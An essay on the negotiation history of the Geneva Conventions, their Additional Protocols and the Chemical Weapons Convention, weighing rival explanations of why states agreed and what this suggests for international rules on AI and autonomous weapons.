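# What the negotiation of the laws of war shows about international norms for AI

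## The treaties, the terms and the rival explanations of agreement

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the international rules on how states may fight and whom they must spare. Most of the rules in force today are in treaties that governments negotiated in Geneva after the Second World War. Those governments had little in common, and included Catholic and communist states, colonial powers and their former colonies. Several delegations expected another war. Governments that want international rules for artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty, because the states whose consent matters most, above all the United States and China, have different political systems and distrust each other.

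### The treaties, and the AI rules under discussion

The oldest Geneva Convention, from 1864, dealt only with wounded soldiers. In April 1949 the Swiss government opened a conference to revise and extend that convention and its successors. The delegates finished on 12 August with four Conventions, which cover the wounded and sick on land; the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea; prisoners of war; and civilians in enemy hands. The civilian convention was new, as was the extension of some basic protections to civil wars. All 196 states that could join have now done so, according to *Support for "Global IHL Initiative" to uphold humanity in war* (Ultes, 2026).

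The 1949 texts contained little about the fighting itself, including bombing. A second Geneva conference, held from 1974 to 1977, wrote two Additional Protocols to fill this large gap. Protocol I applies to wars between states and limits what an attacker may aim at, and Protocol II applies to civil wars. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Swiss organisation that looks after the Conventions and visits prisoners under them, counted 174 parties to Protocol I and 169 to Protocol II in its *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024). Each has since gained one more. Which states have stayed out matters more than the total. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* shows that the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed Protocol I in December 1977 but never ratified it. India, Israel and Turkey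 are not on its list of states at all.

The Chemical Weapons Convention came next. Negotiators adopted its text in Geneva on 3 September 1992, states began signing in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. It has 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and the Arms Control Association lists Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan as having done neither.

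The Geneva texts govern what soldiers do in wartime, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention governs what a state may make and keep in peacetime. A permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sends inspectors to check compliance with the Convention.

Proposals for AI divide along much the same line. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, raise the Geneva kind of question. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by their nature. That November, American and Russian opposition kept a UN arms conference from agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The other proposals would regulate how companies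 and states train and release advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. The chemical treaty is the closer parallel for these proposals, since AI, like chlorine, is dual-use, with both peaceful and harmful applications. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes proposals for international institutions that would set standards, monitor compliance, detect unauthorised AI development or certify national regulators.

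### How a treaty is made

Governments negotiate from a draft, and whoever writes it gains a good deal of influence. For the 1949 Conventions, the ICRC's lawyers did much of the drafting under Jean Pictet. They had no vote at the conference, but *Preparing for War* (van Dijk, 2022), an archival history of the negotiations, credits them with many of the most important proposals, which later looked like the obvious response to the war.

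Delegations then meet, usually with instructions from several ministries that disagree with one another. In 1949 the British Foreign Office worried about prestige and about Britons who might be interned abroad, while the War Office wanted to keep irregular fighters out of the treaty. Delegates adopt the text either by vote or by consensus, which means that no state formally objects. A majority can outvote an objecting state, which can then refuse to join, but under consensus a single state can block adoption. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms exports, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used this to block updates to the control lists.

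A government signs a treaty to show that it intends to join. Ratification, which comes later and often needs a parliament's approval, binds the state. A state that did not sign can still join by accession, as China did with Protocol I in 1983 and France in 2001. Signature and ratification can be many years apart. Britain signed Protocol I in 1977 and ratified it in 1998. When it joins, a state may add a reservation, which declares that a provision will not bind it or will bind it only in part, or a milder declaration of how it interprets the text.

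Three more terms need definitions, and one invented case will do for all of them. Suppose two hostile states share a river.

- **Vagueness** is treaty wording that leaves open what a rule requires in a given case. The two states promise to take "reasonable care" around each other's fishing boats. One of them takes this to mean staying fifty metres away, the other a kilometre. Had the draft named a distance, neither would have signed, so the vagueness is deliberate.
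- **Reciprocity** is keeping a rule because the other side keeps it, and expecting it to stop if one stops. Each navy leaves the fishing boats alone, knowing that its own fishermen will be out on the water tomorrow.
- **Verification** covers the procedures by which parties check that the others comply. The states cap their patrol boats at ten each, and twice a year officers from one side walk along the other's docks and count.

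Protocol I leaves states room to interpret, limit or decline some of its obligations. It obliges attackers to do "everything feasible" to check that a target is military, and defenders to move civilians out of the way "to the maximum extent feasible". On joining, Algeria declared that "feasible" depends on the circumstances, information and means available at the time. Austria declared that it would apply the defender's duty "subject to the requirements of national defence", which removes a fair part of that duty. Protocol I also provides for a fact-finding commission to look into alleged violations, but states have to opt in, and the commitment applies only between states that have done so. By June 2024 only 76 had opted in.

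The Biological Weapons Convention, though outside the laws of war proper, offers the sharpest contrast on verification. It bans a class of weapon, as the chemical treaty does, but has no inspectors. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union joined the convention and ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

### Four explanations of agreement

Scholars and former delegates have given four kinds of explanation for why such different governments agreed, and each leads us to expect different evidence in the drafts, minutes and ministry files.

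The most familiar explanation is that all serious ethical and religious traditions share a moral core. They already condemned killing prisoners or starving civilians, and the horrors of the Second World War moved governments to write this down. If so, delegations from distant cultures should have arrived with similar proposals and disagreed mainly about details, and protection should have gone to those who needed it most. The 1949 record fits the last prediction badly. Pictet's team discussed covering people persecuted by their own government, such as German Jews, but the ICRC dropped the idea. Van Dijk concludes that the Conventions cannot be traced to any universal core and calls them "hybrid constructs" of drafters with contrasting aims. He does grant that the drafters all accepted that wars should have limits. This thin shared moral belief may explain why governments came to Geneva better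 than it explains which rules they agreed on.

Defenders of the moral core often point to human rights, which governments were negotiating at about the same time, and especially to a 1947 survey by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. The survey is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires and got back around sixty replies, according to an article by the anthropologist Mark Goodale in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). The UN Commission on Human Rights, most of whose members had not heard of the survey, voted 8 to 4 against distributing UNESCO's report or using it to draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary* also reports substantive refusals to take part, which he found in the archives. He argues that the survey cannot show that human rights are universal, although scholars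 in the 1990s and 2000s used it that way.

A more modest explanation is that people can agree on rules without agreeing on reasons. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies could share one constitution through an overlapping consensus, in which each group endorses the same principles of justice on grounds drawn from its own doctrine. He distinguished this from a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of forces makes it worthwhile. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described incompletely theorised agreements, in which people accept a rule but disagree about the reasons for it. For example, judges who would never agree on a theory of punishment can still agree that a given sentence is too harsh. Sunstein found agreement mostly in particulars, whereas Rawls looked for it in abstract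 principles. Sunstein's version seems to fit the laws of war better, since delegates had to settle details such as what a prisoner may eat and who may visit the camp, without having to agree on what justice is.

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain had said something similar decades before. In a speech to UNESCO's 1947 conference, printed in his book *The Range of Reason*, he said he was certain that his own justification of human rights was the only true one, but that he could still write a common list of rights with a rationalist who was equally certain of a rival justification. His best-known line comes from a later book, in which people of sharply opposed ideologies explain how they drew up such a list by saying "we agree on these rights providing we are not asked why", as the Catholic Herald quotes it. Maritain was not describing the government delegates who negotiated the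 Universal Declaration, though writers often repeat the line as testimony about its drafting. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, finds that Maritain himself made only a few brief contributions to that process. The line states the idea well but is weak evidence of how diplomats behave.

If delegates in Geneva agreed without sharing reasons, the minutes should show them giving incompatible reasons for supporting the same article. Preambles and statements of principle should have caused more disagreement than operative rules, and delegates would have shortened or dropped them. Disagreements should also arise later, in new cases where the different reasons lead to different answers.

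Another explanation is interest, protected by reciprocity. A government accepts a rule when it expects to gain more from others keeping it than it loses by keeping it itself. Governments don't need to share the same ethics, because every army has soldiers who might be captured. If this is right, the files should show ministries working out which side of a rule they are likely to be on, and rules should be firm where the danger is mutual and weak or missing where one side holds an advantage. Much of the 1949 negotiation fits this explanation. American delegates disliked any discussion of bombing, in which they led, and Soviet delegates tried to widen the protection of civilians partly to curb American air power. Max Huber, a former president of the ICRC, defended leaving out citizens persecuted by their own governments on the same grounds. Van Dijk reports in a shorter account that Huber argued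 the ICRC could succeed only where there was reciprocity, and a government that persecutes its own people expects nothing in return for stopping.

The provisions on civil war do not fit this explanation well, because a government that binds itself towards rebels gets no promise from another state in return. In his book, Van Dijk also makes the broader objection that the drafters' ideas influenced the text, which they would not have done if power and military need had been the drafters' main motives.

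The last explanation is power and social pressure, meaning pressure that comes from isolation or loss of standing rather than from force or payment. Power explains why strong states got their way, and social pressure explains why they sometimes gave in. The Swiss government assured Britain and the United States that it would not raise matters they considered political, so that they would not walk out, and strict limits on bombing dropped off the agenda. But delegations had to look responsive when victims of occupation demanded a ban on taking hostages, and Soviet speakers were quick to compare Western colonial campaigns to fascist ones. The telltale evidence would be a government voting for a rule in Geneva while its ministries complained in private papers about having to.

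These explanations can all be true of the same conference, or even of the same delegate. Vague wording does little to separate them, though readers tend to take it as a sign of moral disagreement. Delegates who disagree about reasons use it, but so do those who are protecting a military advantage or want credit for a rule they do not intend to follow. Telling these motives apart requires the discarded drafts and the delegates' instructions from their governments.

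### What a few treaties can prove

In 1949, rival great powers agreed on limits while they were preparing to fight each other. That one case is enough to refute the common claim that such agreement is impossible. Van Dijk thinks the preparations helped, because governments that expected a war had a reason to care how their own people would be treated in it.

Estimating how often agreement succeeds, or what brings it about, is much harder. Three sets of treaties is a very small sample, and they are not independent. The 1977 Protocols supplement the 1949 Conventions, and the designers of the OPCW modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. All three are also successes, while other proposals stalled. For decades, great-power opposition held up the protections for civilians that the ICRC had proposed between the wars. Vague wording in all three successes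 would be little evidence that vagueness helps until someone checks the failures, which may well be just as vague. The 1949 negotiations also came close to failing. The British delegation seriously considered walking out, and both Britain and the United States thought about not signing the civilian convention.

States can also agree to a text without obeying it. Ultes reports that the ICRC now counts more than 130 active armed conflicts, over twice as many as fifteen years ago, and that violations are rising while ratification of the Conventions is at its maximum.

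Finally, much of the early history comes from the people who did the drafting. Pictet edited the ICRC's *Commentary* on the Conventions, published between 1952 and 1959, and lawyers still treat it as the authoritative account of what the delegates meant. British and French delegates published their own versions. These accounts tend to play down the Cold War quarrels and emphasise shared humanity, much as one would expect from people who were proud of the result and wanted governments to honour it. Van Dijk wrote his book to challenge that tradition, and he has his own thesis to defend. Where the two accounts conflict, the best check is to compare the confidential reports of several governments, since delegates reporting to Moscow and to London had no chance to coordinate what they wrote.

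## Comparisons of moral traditions and surveys across countries

The official account of the laws of war is still that they rest on values common to all cultures. In *At 77, the Geneva Conventions remain indispensable to humanity and global stability*, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric (2026) wrote that states committed themselves in 1949 to "universal redlines". Historians can check this belief against what older traditions taught about war, and pollsters can check it by asking people in many countries what they think now. Two diplomatic disputes are also useful evidence, because in each, delegates had to express a supposedly shared value in a symbol or a sentence.

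### Old rules beside treaty articles

Parallels between traditional customs and the laws of war are easy to find, and an ICRC article for the Geneva Conventions' 75th anniversary lists several from Africa. Somali custom, mixed with Islamic law, recognises people who are *biri-ma-geydo*, "spared from the spear", because they take no part in the fighting. Article 3, common to all four Conventions, protects much the same people in civil wars. The Ashanti, in what is now Ghana, beat a royal drum before a battle to call up the warriors and warn everybody else, and Protocol I obliges attackers to warn civilians where they can. Fulani warriors were not supposed to desecrate tombs or places of worship, and the Conventions protect graves.

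Islamic law has the most developed body of such rules outside Europe. Abu Bakr, the first caliph, is said to have told an army leaving for Syria not to mutilate the dead, kill women, children or old men, cut down fruit trees, or disturb monks. Article 3 also bans mutilation. In India, the Laws of Manu, a Hindu code about two thousand years old, forbade warriors to strike a man who was surrendering with joined hands, asleep, disarmed or only watching. Protocol I likewise protects enemies who surrender or are unconscious. The *Sima Fa*, an ancient Chinese military manual, recommended giving wounded enemies medicine and sending them home. This is more generous than the First Geneva Convention, which requires an army to treat them but lets it keep them as prisoners.

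The traditions differ over who deserves this protection. Manu wrote for a warrior caste about honourable combat with its equals. In 1139 a church council in Rome condemned the use of crossbows and bows against Christians but did not mention other targets. Michel Veuthey, in an essay for the faith network JLIFLC (2016), credits the Spanish theologians Vitoria, Suárez and Las Casas with arguing that the guarantees belonged to the whole human race. Muslim jurists disagreed. Most said armies should spare old men, monks and peasants because they did not fight, but al-Shafi'i, who founded one of the main legal schools, held in one of his recorded opinions that an army could kill them. Many jurists also let a commander choose between freeing, ransoming, enslaving and executing prisoners. Every choice except freeing them would now break the Third Convention.

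The reasons differ as well. For Abu Bakr the rules were religious commands, and for Manu they protected the warrior's own honour. Sunzi, the Chinese strategist, advised treating captured soldiers well because they would strengthen one's own army. In an early Buddhist text, the Buddha tells a soldier that a man who dies in battle wanting to kill will be reborn in hell. This warning concerns the killer's state of mind and doesn't identify any class of people he should spare. The ICRC says only that Buddhism and the laws of war share the intention of reducing suffering "to a certain extent". The differences matter more when conditions change and the reasons no longer lead to the same conduct. For example, a commander who spares prisoners because they are useful has no reason to feed them once food runs short.

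Whether an enemy's breach of a rule releases you from it is probably the hardest question, and people within the same tradition have disagreed about it. In the *Mahabharata*, a Sanskrit epic, the dying Bhishma advises a king to fight a deceitful enemy with deceit, but a few verses later says that death in a righteous fight is better than victory by sin. Muslim commentators tell how Muhammad, seeing his uncle's mutilated body after a battle, swore to do the same to the enemy, but gave this up after a revelation that allowed an equal response and praised patience. In 638 BC Duke Xiang of Song refused to attack a Chu army while it was crossing a river. He lost the battle, and his minister told him he did not understand war. The 1949 Conventions ban reprisals (normally forbidden acts that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the rules) against the people they protect. On this point,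 the treaties are stricter than many of the traditions that are supposed to underlie them.

A sceptic can object that anyone who starts from the treaty and searches the world's literature for matching lines will find some. The same chapter of Manu that protects the sleeping enemy also advises a king besieging a town to spoil its food, fuel and water, which Protocol I forbids if the aim is to starve civilians. Deuteronomy forbids cutting down fruit trees in a siege, much as Abu Bakr did, but a few verses earlier it commands that nothing be left alive in certain cities. A fair test would pick the societies without knowing what they taught and count the permissive rules along with the protective ones, which lists like the ICRC's do not do.

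The ICRC also claims that these cultures helped shape the Conventions, and the objection to this historical claim is even stronger. Ghana and Somalia were under foreign rule in 1949 and had no delegations in Geneva. Van Dijk, interviewed in Völkerrechtsblog's *Retold Histories of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* (2024), calls the drafting "breathtakingly Eurocentric" and thinks practitioners hold on to myths about it because they have a lot at stake.

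Defenders of the shared core can reply that they don't need the historical claim. If Somali herders and Sanskrit lawyers arrived at similar limits without contact with Geneva, that is better evidence of a common human response than copying would be. Defenders can also point out that Algeria's independence movement adopted the Conventions in 1960, in the middle of its war with France, and that Oliver Tambo went to Switzerland in 1980 to do the same for the African National Congress. Van Dijk finds that the Algerians worked out their own idea of restraint for people fighting an occupier and did not simply take over the European one. But he also sees them as claiming rights, and liberation movements had an obvious interest in having their captured fighters treated as prisoners of war rather than criminals.

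Moral traditions do seem to converge at a very general level. Nearly every tradition that has left a record holds that soldiers should not kill certain people. The traditions differ on who those people are, and that was most of what the delegates in Geneva had to negotiate.

### One rule, several emblems

The sign that protects army medics gives a cleaner test, since no government in the dispute openly defended shooting at them. In *Red Cross, Red Crescent, Red Crystal*, François Bugnion (2007) uses the ICRC's archives to describe how a conference in 1863 chose a white armlet with a red cross. The minutes give no reason for the cross, and Bugnion finds no sign that the founders meant it religiously or considered that others might take it that way. The sign had to be the same everywhere so that soldiers could recognise it at a distance.

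In November 1876, on the eve of war with Russia, the Ottoman government announced that its ambulances would use a red crescent, because the cross offended Muslim soldiers. It promised to go on respecting the red cross on enemy ambulances. The other states accepted this for that war only. Persia later asked for a red lion and sun, and Siam for a red flame. Delegates at the conferences of 1899, 1906 and 1907 kept a single official emblem but let states file reservations, so in practice there were several. In 1906 they also added a sentence explaining that the cross was the Swiss flag with its colours reversed, as a compliment to Switzerland, but this did not persuade the Ottomans or the Persians to adopt the cross.

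A conference in 1929 recognised the red crescent and the red lion and sun, but only for countries already using them. Bugnion calls the solution flawed because the conference granted three requests while declaring that it would grant no more. Within six years, relief societies in Palestine and Afghanistan had proposed a red shield of David and a red archway.

By 1949 the delegates had several proposals for the protective sign. The Netherlands proposed a new sign for everyone, a Red Cross conference had recommended going back to the cross alone, Burma suggested that each state choose its own sign, and Israel asked for the red shield of David as one more exception. Only the Dutch and Burmese proposals would have treated all states alike without favouring an existing symbol, and both failed. Western states rejected a new sign out of attachment to tradition, and some Muslim states rejected it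 for religious reasons. Israel's proposal lost in committee by 21 votes to 10, then in the full conference by 22 to 21, and on a last attempt by 24 to 18.

The vote did not split simply along religious lines. The news agency JTA reported in *Israel Defeated at Red Cross Conference* that the Swiss and Syrian delegates and the ICRC's president spoke against Israel, while France and Argentina supported it and Britain was lobbying against it. The decisive ballot was secret, according to JTA's *Israel Fails in Second Attempt to Win Recognition for Red Mogen Dovid*, so individual states' motives are hard to determine. Bugnion points out that far more states voted no than were in conflict with Israel, and argues that most opponents feared many new emblems would follow as colonies became independent.

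Israel ratified the Conventions anyway, with a reservation that it would use its own emblem and respect the others. Only Lebanon and the United States formally objected. The restriction on emblems mostly hurt the national relief societies. The ICRC could not recognise Israel's society, and it refused to recognise Kazakhstan's because it used a cross and crescent side by side. That emblem suited a population divided almost equally between Christians and Muslims, but the Kazakh society gave it up and adopted the crescent.

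The eventual solution was a third sign, the red crystal, a diamond-shaped red frame in which a society can place its own symbol. Diplomats had hoped to adopt it by consensus in December 2005, after the Israeli and Palestinian emergency services signed an agreement, but the talks stalled over Syrian demands. Switzerland then called a vote, which Swiss officials defended in Swissinfo's *New Red Cross emblem leaves bitter taste* as the only option left. The protocol passed by 98 votes to 27, with 10 abstentions. The Red Cross movement admitted the Israeli and Palestinian societies the following June, after what Swissinfo's *Red Cross opened to Israel* called another "rare vote".

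Governments kept the rule for well over a century while failing to agree on a symbol for it. This fits Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorised agreements better than the idea of a shared moral language. Allowing several symbols also caused little difficulty in this case, because a soldier can learn to recognise three signs, whereas three different definitions of a medic would have undermined the protection.

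### The Martens Clause

The most famous appeal to shared values in the laws of war came out of a dispute that delegates to the 1899 Hague Peace Conference could not settle. They were trying to write rules for land warfare and disagreed about people who take up arms in occupied territory. Belgium, a small country that expected to be invaded, did not want to sign anything that gave an occupier legal rights over its citizens or made resisters criminals. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, proposed an article preserving the population's right to resist. Germany, which had a large army and was more likely to be the occupier, rejected it.

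Fyodor Martens, the Russian jurist presiding, read out a declaration that, in cases the rules did not cover, civilians and fighters would remain protected by the law of nations, as derived from established usage, "the laws of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Belgian delegate said he could now accept the disputed articles, the British proposal was dropped, and the declaration went into the convention's preamble. The ICRC describes it as a compromise over fighters whom the rules did not recognise as prisoners of war, and the Russian lawyer Ivanenko (2022), in *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause*, calls it "spontaneous".

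The clause won agreement because it left the question open. A Belgian could read it as protecting resisters, while a German could read it as leaving their fate to the occupier. When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, its troops killed more than six thousand Belgian and French civilians, usually claiming that snipers had fired on them. The clause did not protect these people, and firmer wording probably would not have saved many of them, since the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer found that the snipers were largely imaginary.

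The Martens Clause's appeal to humanity was narrower than it sounds today. Only 26 states attended the 1899 Hague conference, about twenty of them European, and the clause referred to the usages of "civilized" nations. The British delegate John Ardagh defended expanding bullets there on the ground that ordinary ones did not reliably stop "savages".

Some lawyers conclude that the Martens Clause was a diplomatic trick with little humanitarian purpose. Antonio Cassese argued something close to this in 2000, and the Lieber Institute's *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause* also says that Martens drafted it to overcome a deadlock. He may still have believed in it. The clause could only break the deadlock if delegates found it embarrassing to reject, so they must at least have expected their publics or each other to take humanity seriously. This is weak evidence for shared values but decent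 evidence for social pressure.

Lawyers' later use of the clause may matter more than Martens's reasons for writing it. Delegates put versions of it into the 1949 Conventions and the 1977 Protocol I, which dropped the phrase "civilized peoples". The ICRC now regards it as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty because they follow it and accept it as law. Giladi's *The enactment of irony* describes how lawyers have "puzzled over, historicized, celebrated, and re-enacted" the clause. Campaigners against autonomous weapons also rely on it. In 2018, Human Rights Watch argued that machines which choose whom to kill offend the public conscience, and cited opinion polls as evidence.

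### What people told the Red Cross

The largest study of public opinion on the rules of war is the ICRC's *People on War* project. *The People on War Report* (1999) covers the first round, in which the American polling firm Greenberg Research interviewed 12,860 people in twelve countries or regions that had lived through war, including Afghanistan, Bosnia, Colombia and Somalia. Researchers also held 105 focus groups and 324 long interviews. They ran shorter surveys in Switzerland and every permanent member of the UN Security Council except China, where they could not arrange one. Greenberg reported a near-universal belief in the war-torn countries that the growing threat to civilians was wrong.

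The second round of the ICRC's *People on War* (2016) surveyed 17,762 people in 16 countries, including China, which the first round left out. Of these, 83% said that fighters should avoid civilians as much as possible when attacking the enemy, and majorities said so everywhere except South Sudan, where 49% did. Only 59% said it was wrong to attack enemy fighters in a populated town knowing that many civilians would die. That share was 78% in the countries that had been through war and 50% in Switzerland and the permanent members of the Security Council. In the United States, 78% wanted fighters to avoid civilians, but only 36% thought the attack on the town was wrong.

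The table gives the results for eight of the countries, from ICRC, beside each country's position on Protocol I.

| Country | Attack on a populated town is wrong | Torture of a captured fighter for information is allowed | One side's breach gives the other the right to do the same | Protocol I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75% | 15% | 59% | party |
| France | 54% | 26% | 30% | party |
| Israel | 23% | 50% | 39% | not a party |
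| Nigeria | 81% | 70% | 48% | party |
| Russia | 68% | 20% | 33% | party |
| Switzerland | 68% | 18% | 13% | party |
| United Kingdom | 46% | 26% | 23% | party |
| United States | 36% | 46% | 33% | signed, not ratified |

The countries cannot be ranked from more to less humane, because their answers varied by question. Chinese respondents were among the strictest about attacks on towns and torture, but they were also the most willing to say that an enemy's breach justifies committing the same breach in return, a point on which the older traditions wavered. Nigerian respondents condemned attacks on towns but accepted torture. A single global figure such as 83% hides these differences.

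There is also reason to be careful with the numbers. The ICRC itself says that the 2016 survey "was not an academic study". The Chinese sample came from an online panel in ten big cities, and the South Sudanese one from telephone interviews in the capital. Interviewers found Syrians by asking those they met in Lebanon to suggest others. In Yemen, 100% of the 802 people reached by telephone said that attacks on towns, torture, starving civilians, and attacks on hospitals and monuments were wrong. Real populations do not answer so uniformly, and some of the agreement probably came from the interviewers or from fear of who was listening.

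Comparisons over time are shaky. Acceptance of torture for information appeared to rise from 28% in 1999 to 36% in 2016, but both the list of countries and the question had changed.

### Opinion and signature

The table does show one match between public opinion and treaty membership. Israelis and Americans were the least likely to condemn the attack on a town, and Israel and the United States are the only countries in the table that are not parties to Protocol I. But their governments made that choice decades before the survey, so the publics may have learned their views from official arguments. There is no such match on torture. Every state in the survey had ratified the UN Convention against Torture, including Nigeria, where 70% would allow torture.

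Treaties seem to have at most a small effect on people's views. For a later ICRC survey, *Millennials on War* (2019), Ipsos interviewed 16,288 people aged 20 to 35 in 16 countries. Before asking whether torture was ever acceptable, it told a random half of them that 165 countries had joined a ban on torture. Of those who were told, 59% said torture was never acceptable, compared with 55% of the rest. The increase was 13 points in Israel and 10 in the United States, but in Colombia the information seems to have lowered opposition to torture by 8 points.

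Weapons give the clearest evidence that public opinion does not decide what governments sign. In the same survey, nearly equal shares of people said that the use of chemical (81%), biological (83%) and nuclear weapons (84%) is never acceptable. Yet of the three bans, only the chemical one has inspectors, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Something other than moral disapproval must explain the difference, such as how useful generals think each weapon is or how easily a rival could hide it.

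The ICRC also had Ipsos ask directly about the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Overall, 54% wanted their country to join and 20% did not. Support reached 71% in Switzerland, whose government voted for the text in 2017 but declined to sign it, a decision it confirmed in 2024. Of those polled, 59% had never heard of the treaty until the interviewer explained it, so voters may not care enough to punish a government over it, though the Swiss decision can also be read as a democracy ignoring its voters. In addition, 49% thought nuclear weapons were an effective deterrent, which weighs against joining.

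Polls on autonomous weapons follow a similar pattern. An Ipsos poll for Human Rights Watch, conducted in 28 countries at the turn of 2021, found 62% opposed and 21% in favour. Majorities were opposed in China and even in the United States and Russia, whose diplomats have resisted a mandate to negotiate a treaty. This opposition may be weaker than it looks. In survey experiments with Americans, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) found that support for developing such weapons rose when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were building them, and that people became much more willing to use them to protect American soldiers. Governments would be making their decisions under those conditions. People also disagree about the likely effects. When the ICRC's pollsters asked in 2019 what would happen if robots and drones replaced human soldiers, 36% expected more civilian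 deaths and 32% expected fewer.

The Moral Machine, the best-known attempt to map moral opinion about machines, was a website that asked visitors to choose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should hit. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Most people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Countries fell into three broad groups, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The visitors were volunteers, disproportionately young men with degrees, and real cars almost never face such a choice. The survey is of interest mainly for how regulators answered the same question. A German government commission had already ruled on principle in 2017 that cars must not choose victims by age or any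 other personal feature, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data.

More recent surveys ask about AI in general, and people in very different countries say they want it regulated. Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. Like the 83% who want soldiers to avoid civilians, this majority includes people who would disagree once someone proposed a particular rule. Another problem is who would write the rules. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI well, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

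## The records of the 1949 Geneva conference

The papers of the 1949 conference record what governments were prepared to sign, and sometimes why, whereas polls record what people approve of. The Swiss government published the minutes in a *Final Record* of several thousand pages, but van Dijk warns that editors reworked them heavily and that delegates settled many key questions away from note-takers and journalists. Ben-Nun (2020), in *The Fourth Geneva Convention for Civilians*, likewise found that the printed version shortened a speech that stenographers had taken down in full. Historians therefore rely on what delegates wrote home, which has its own gaps. British delegates had strict instructions and reported constantly to London, so British papers are plentiful, while Soviet ones are few. On the most controversial points, some delegates tried to leave no written record.

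### Two accounts of the drafting

Most lawyers learned Pictet's version, in which the ICRC extended protection to one group of victims after another, from the wounded soldiers of 1864 to the civilians of 1949, and governments shaken by the war accepted most of its proposals. A good deal of evidence supports this account. The delegates agreed unanimously that civilians deserved protection. Pictet followed the UN Commission on Human Rights closely while he worked, and his civilian draft banned collective punishment and required humane treatment "in all circumstances". Some delegates also had personal reasons to mean what they said. Georges Cahen-Salvador, the Frenchman who chaired the committee on the civilian convention, had fled a transport to Auschwitz with his family and found asylum in the canton of Geneva in 1943. Ben-Nun calls the civilian convention "a treaty after trauma".

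The Second World War may have led to the adoption of the convention on civilians, but the idea for it came earlier. The ICRC's *Drafting history 1949 Geneva Conventions* lists a draft convention on enemy civilians from a Red Cross conference in Tokyo in 1934, and van Dijk traces the idea to the 1920s.

A country's suffering in the war also did not reliably predict how its delegation behaved. France had been occupied, yet it accepted a clause that lets a state withhold some of the civilian convention's rights from people it suspects of endangering its security. Only a few years after the Blitz, Britain defended its freedom to bomb. Some formerly occupied countries refused to ban the death penalty.

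The ICRC also had its own interest in a successful conference, which would restore its standing. Bugnion, the Red Cross's own historian, recalls in *The Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* that the organisation had found itself "in the dock" after the war, accused of silence about the concentration camps and blamed for the fate of Soviet prisoners. Pictet later wrote that the secret of work like the conference's was to keep it realistic.

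Van Dijk sees the delegates as preparing for the next war more than reacting to the last one. Some feared invasion and wanted to restrain occupiers, while others wanted to avoid restrictions in their colonies. Pictet's account better explains where the drafts came from, but van Dijk's is better on which parts survived. Van Dijk also has the stronger evidence on whether agreement needed shared values, because he shows one delegation arguing for conflicting positions. French delegates, with the Nazi occupation in mind, demanded rights for resistance fighters in wars between states, and then tried to reconcile this with their own campaign against rebels in Indochina.

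### Who had a seat

Fifty-nine states sent delegations with full powers. The hosts' invitations had favoured Europe. For the first large meeting of government experts, in 1947, the ICRC initially invited only the states that had signed the Allies' wartime declaration of 1942, which left out Thailand, among others. For 1949 the Swiss government invited only recognised states that had already signed an earlier Geneva Convention. It did not press hesitant Arab governments to send more delegates, and it did not invite African liberation movements, even as observers. Swiss officials thought non-Europeans had less experience applying the laws of war and feared the colonial powers would object.

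Some of the parties then at war had no seat at the conference. Nationalist delegates represented China, although the communists were about to win the civil war. The Indonesian Republicans, who were fighting the Dutch, were also absent. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Global Histories of International Law's Practice in Wartime* (2024), van Dijk describes how they used the rules to persuade foreign opinion to see the Dutch offensives as a colonial reconquest marked by war crimes. Vietnamese nationalists and communists tried something similar with less success.

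Most colonies joined the Conventions after independence, many by declaring that they inherited their former rulers' obligations. The People's Republic of China ratified them in 1956. Near-universal membership is therefore good evidence that governments of every kind can accept the rules, but not that they all helped to write them. Pictet admitted that people often called the Conventions "made by Europeans for Europeans".

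### How the Soviet Union came round

The Soviet government at first boycotted the revision. Germany had let huge numbers of Soviet prisoners die and had excused this on the grounds that the Soviet Union never joined the 1929 convention on prisoners of war. The ICRC had taken a similarly narrow view of its own powers to help the prisoners, and the Soviet government regarded it as a friend of fascism.

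French diplomats thought that a treaty without the Eastern bloc would have no practical effect. Ben-Nun used the French foreign ministry's archive to trace their efforts to involve the bloc from the spring of 1947. The diplomats approached the Soviet Red Cross rather than the government, partly through Pierre Depage, the head of the Belgian Red Cross and a communist with old contacts in Moscow. By February 1948 the Soviet government was telling the French ambassador that it looked favourably on revising the conventions. Bulgaria followed in June with a memorandum that supported better protection for civilians and partisans.

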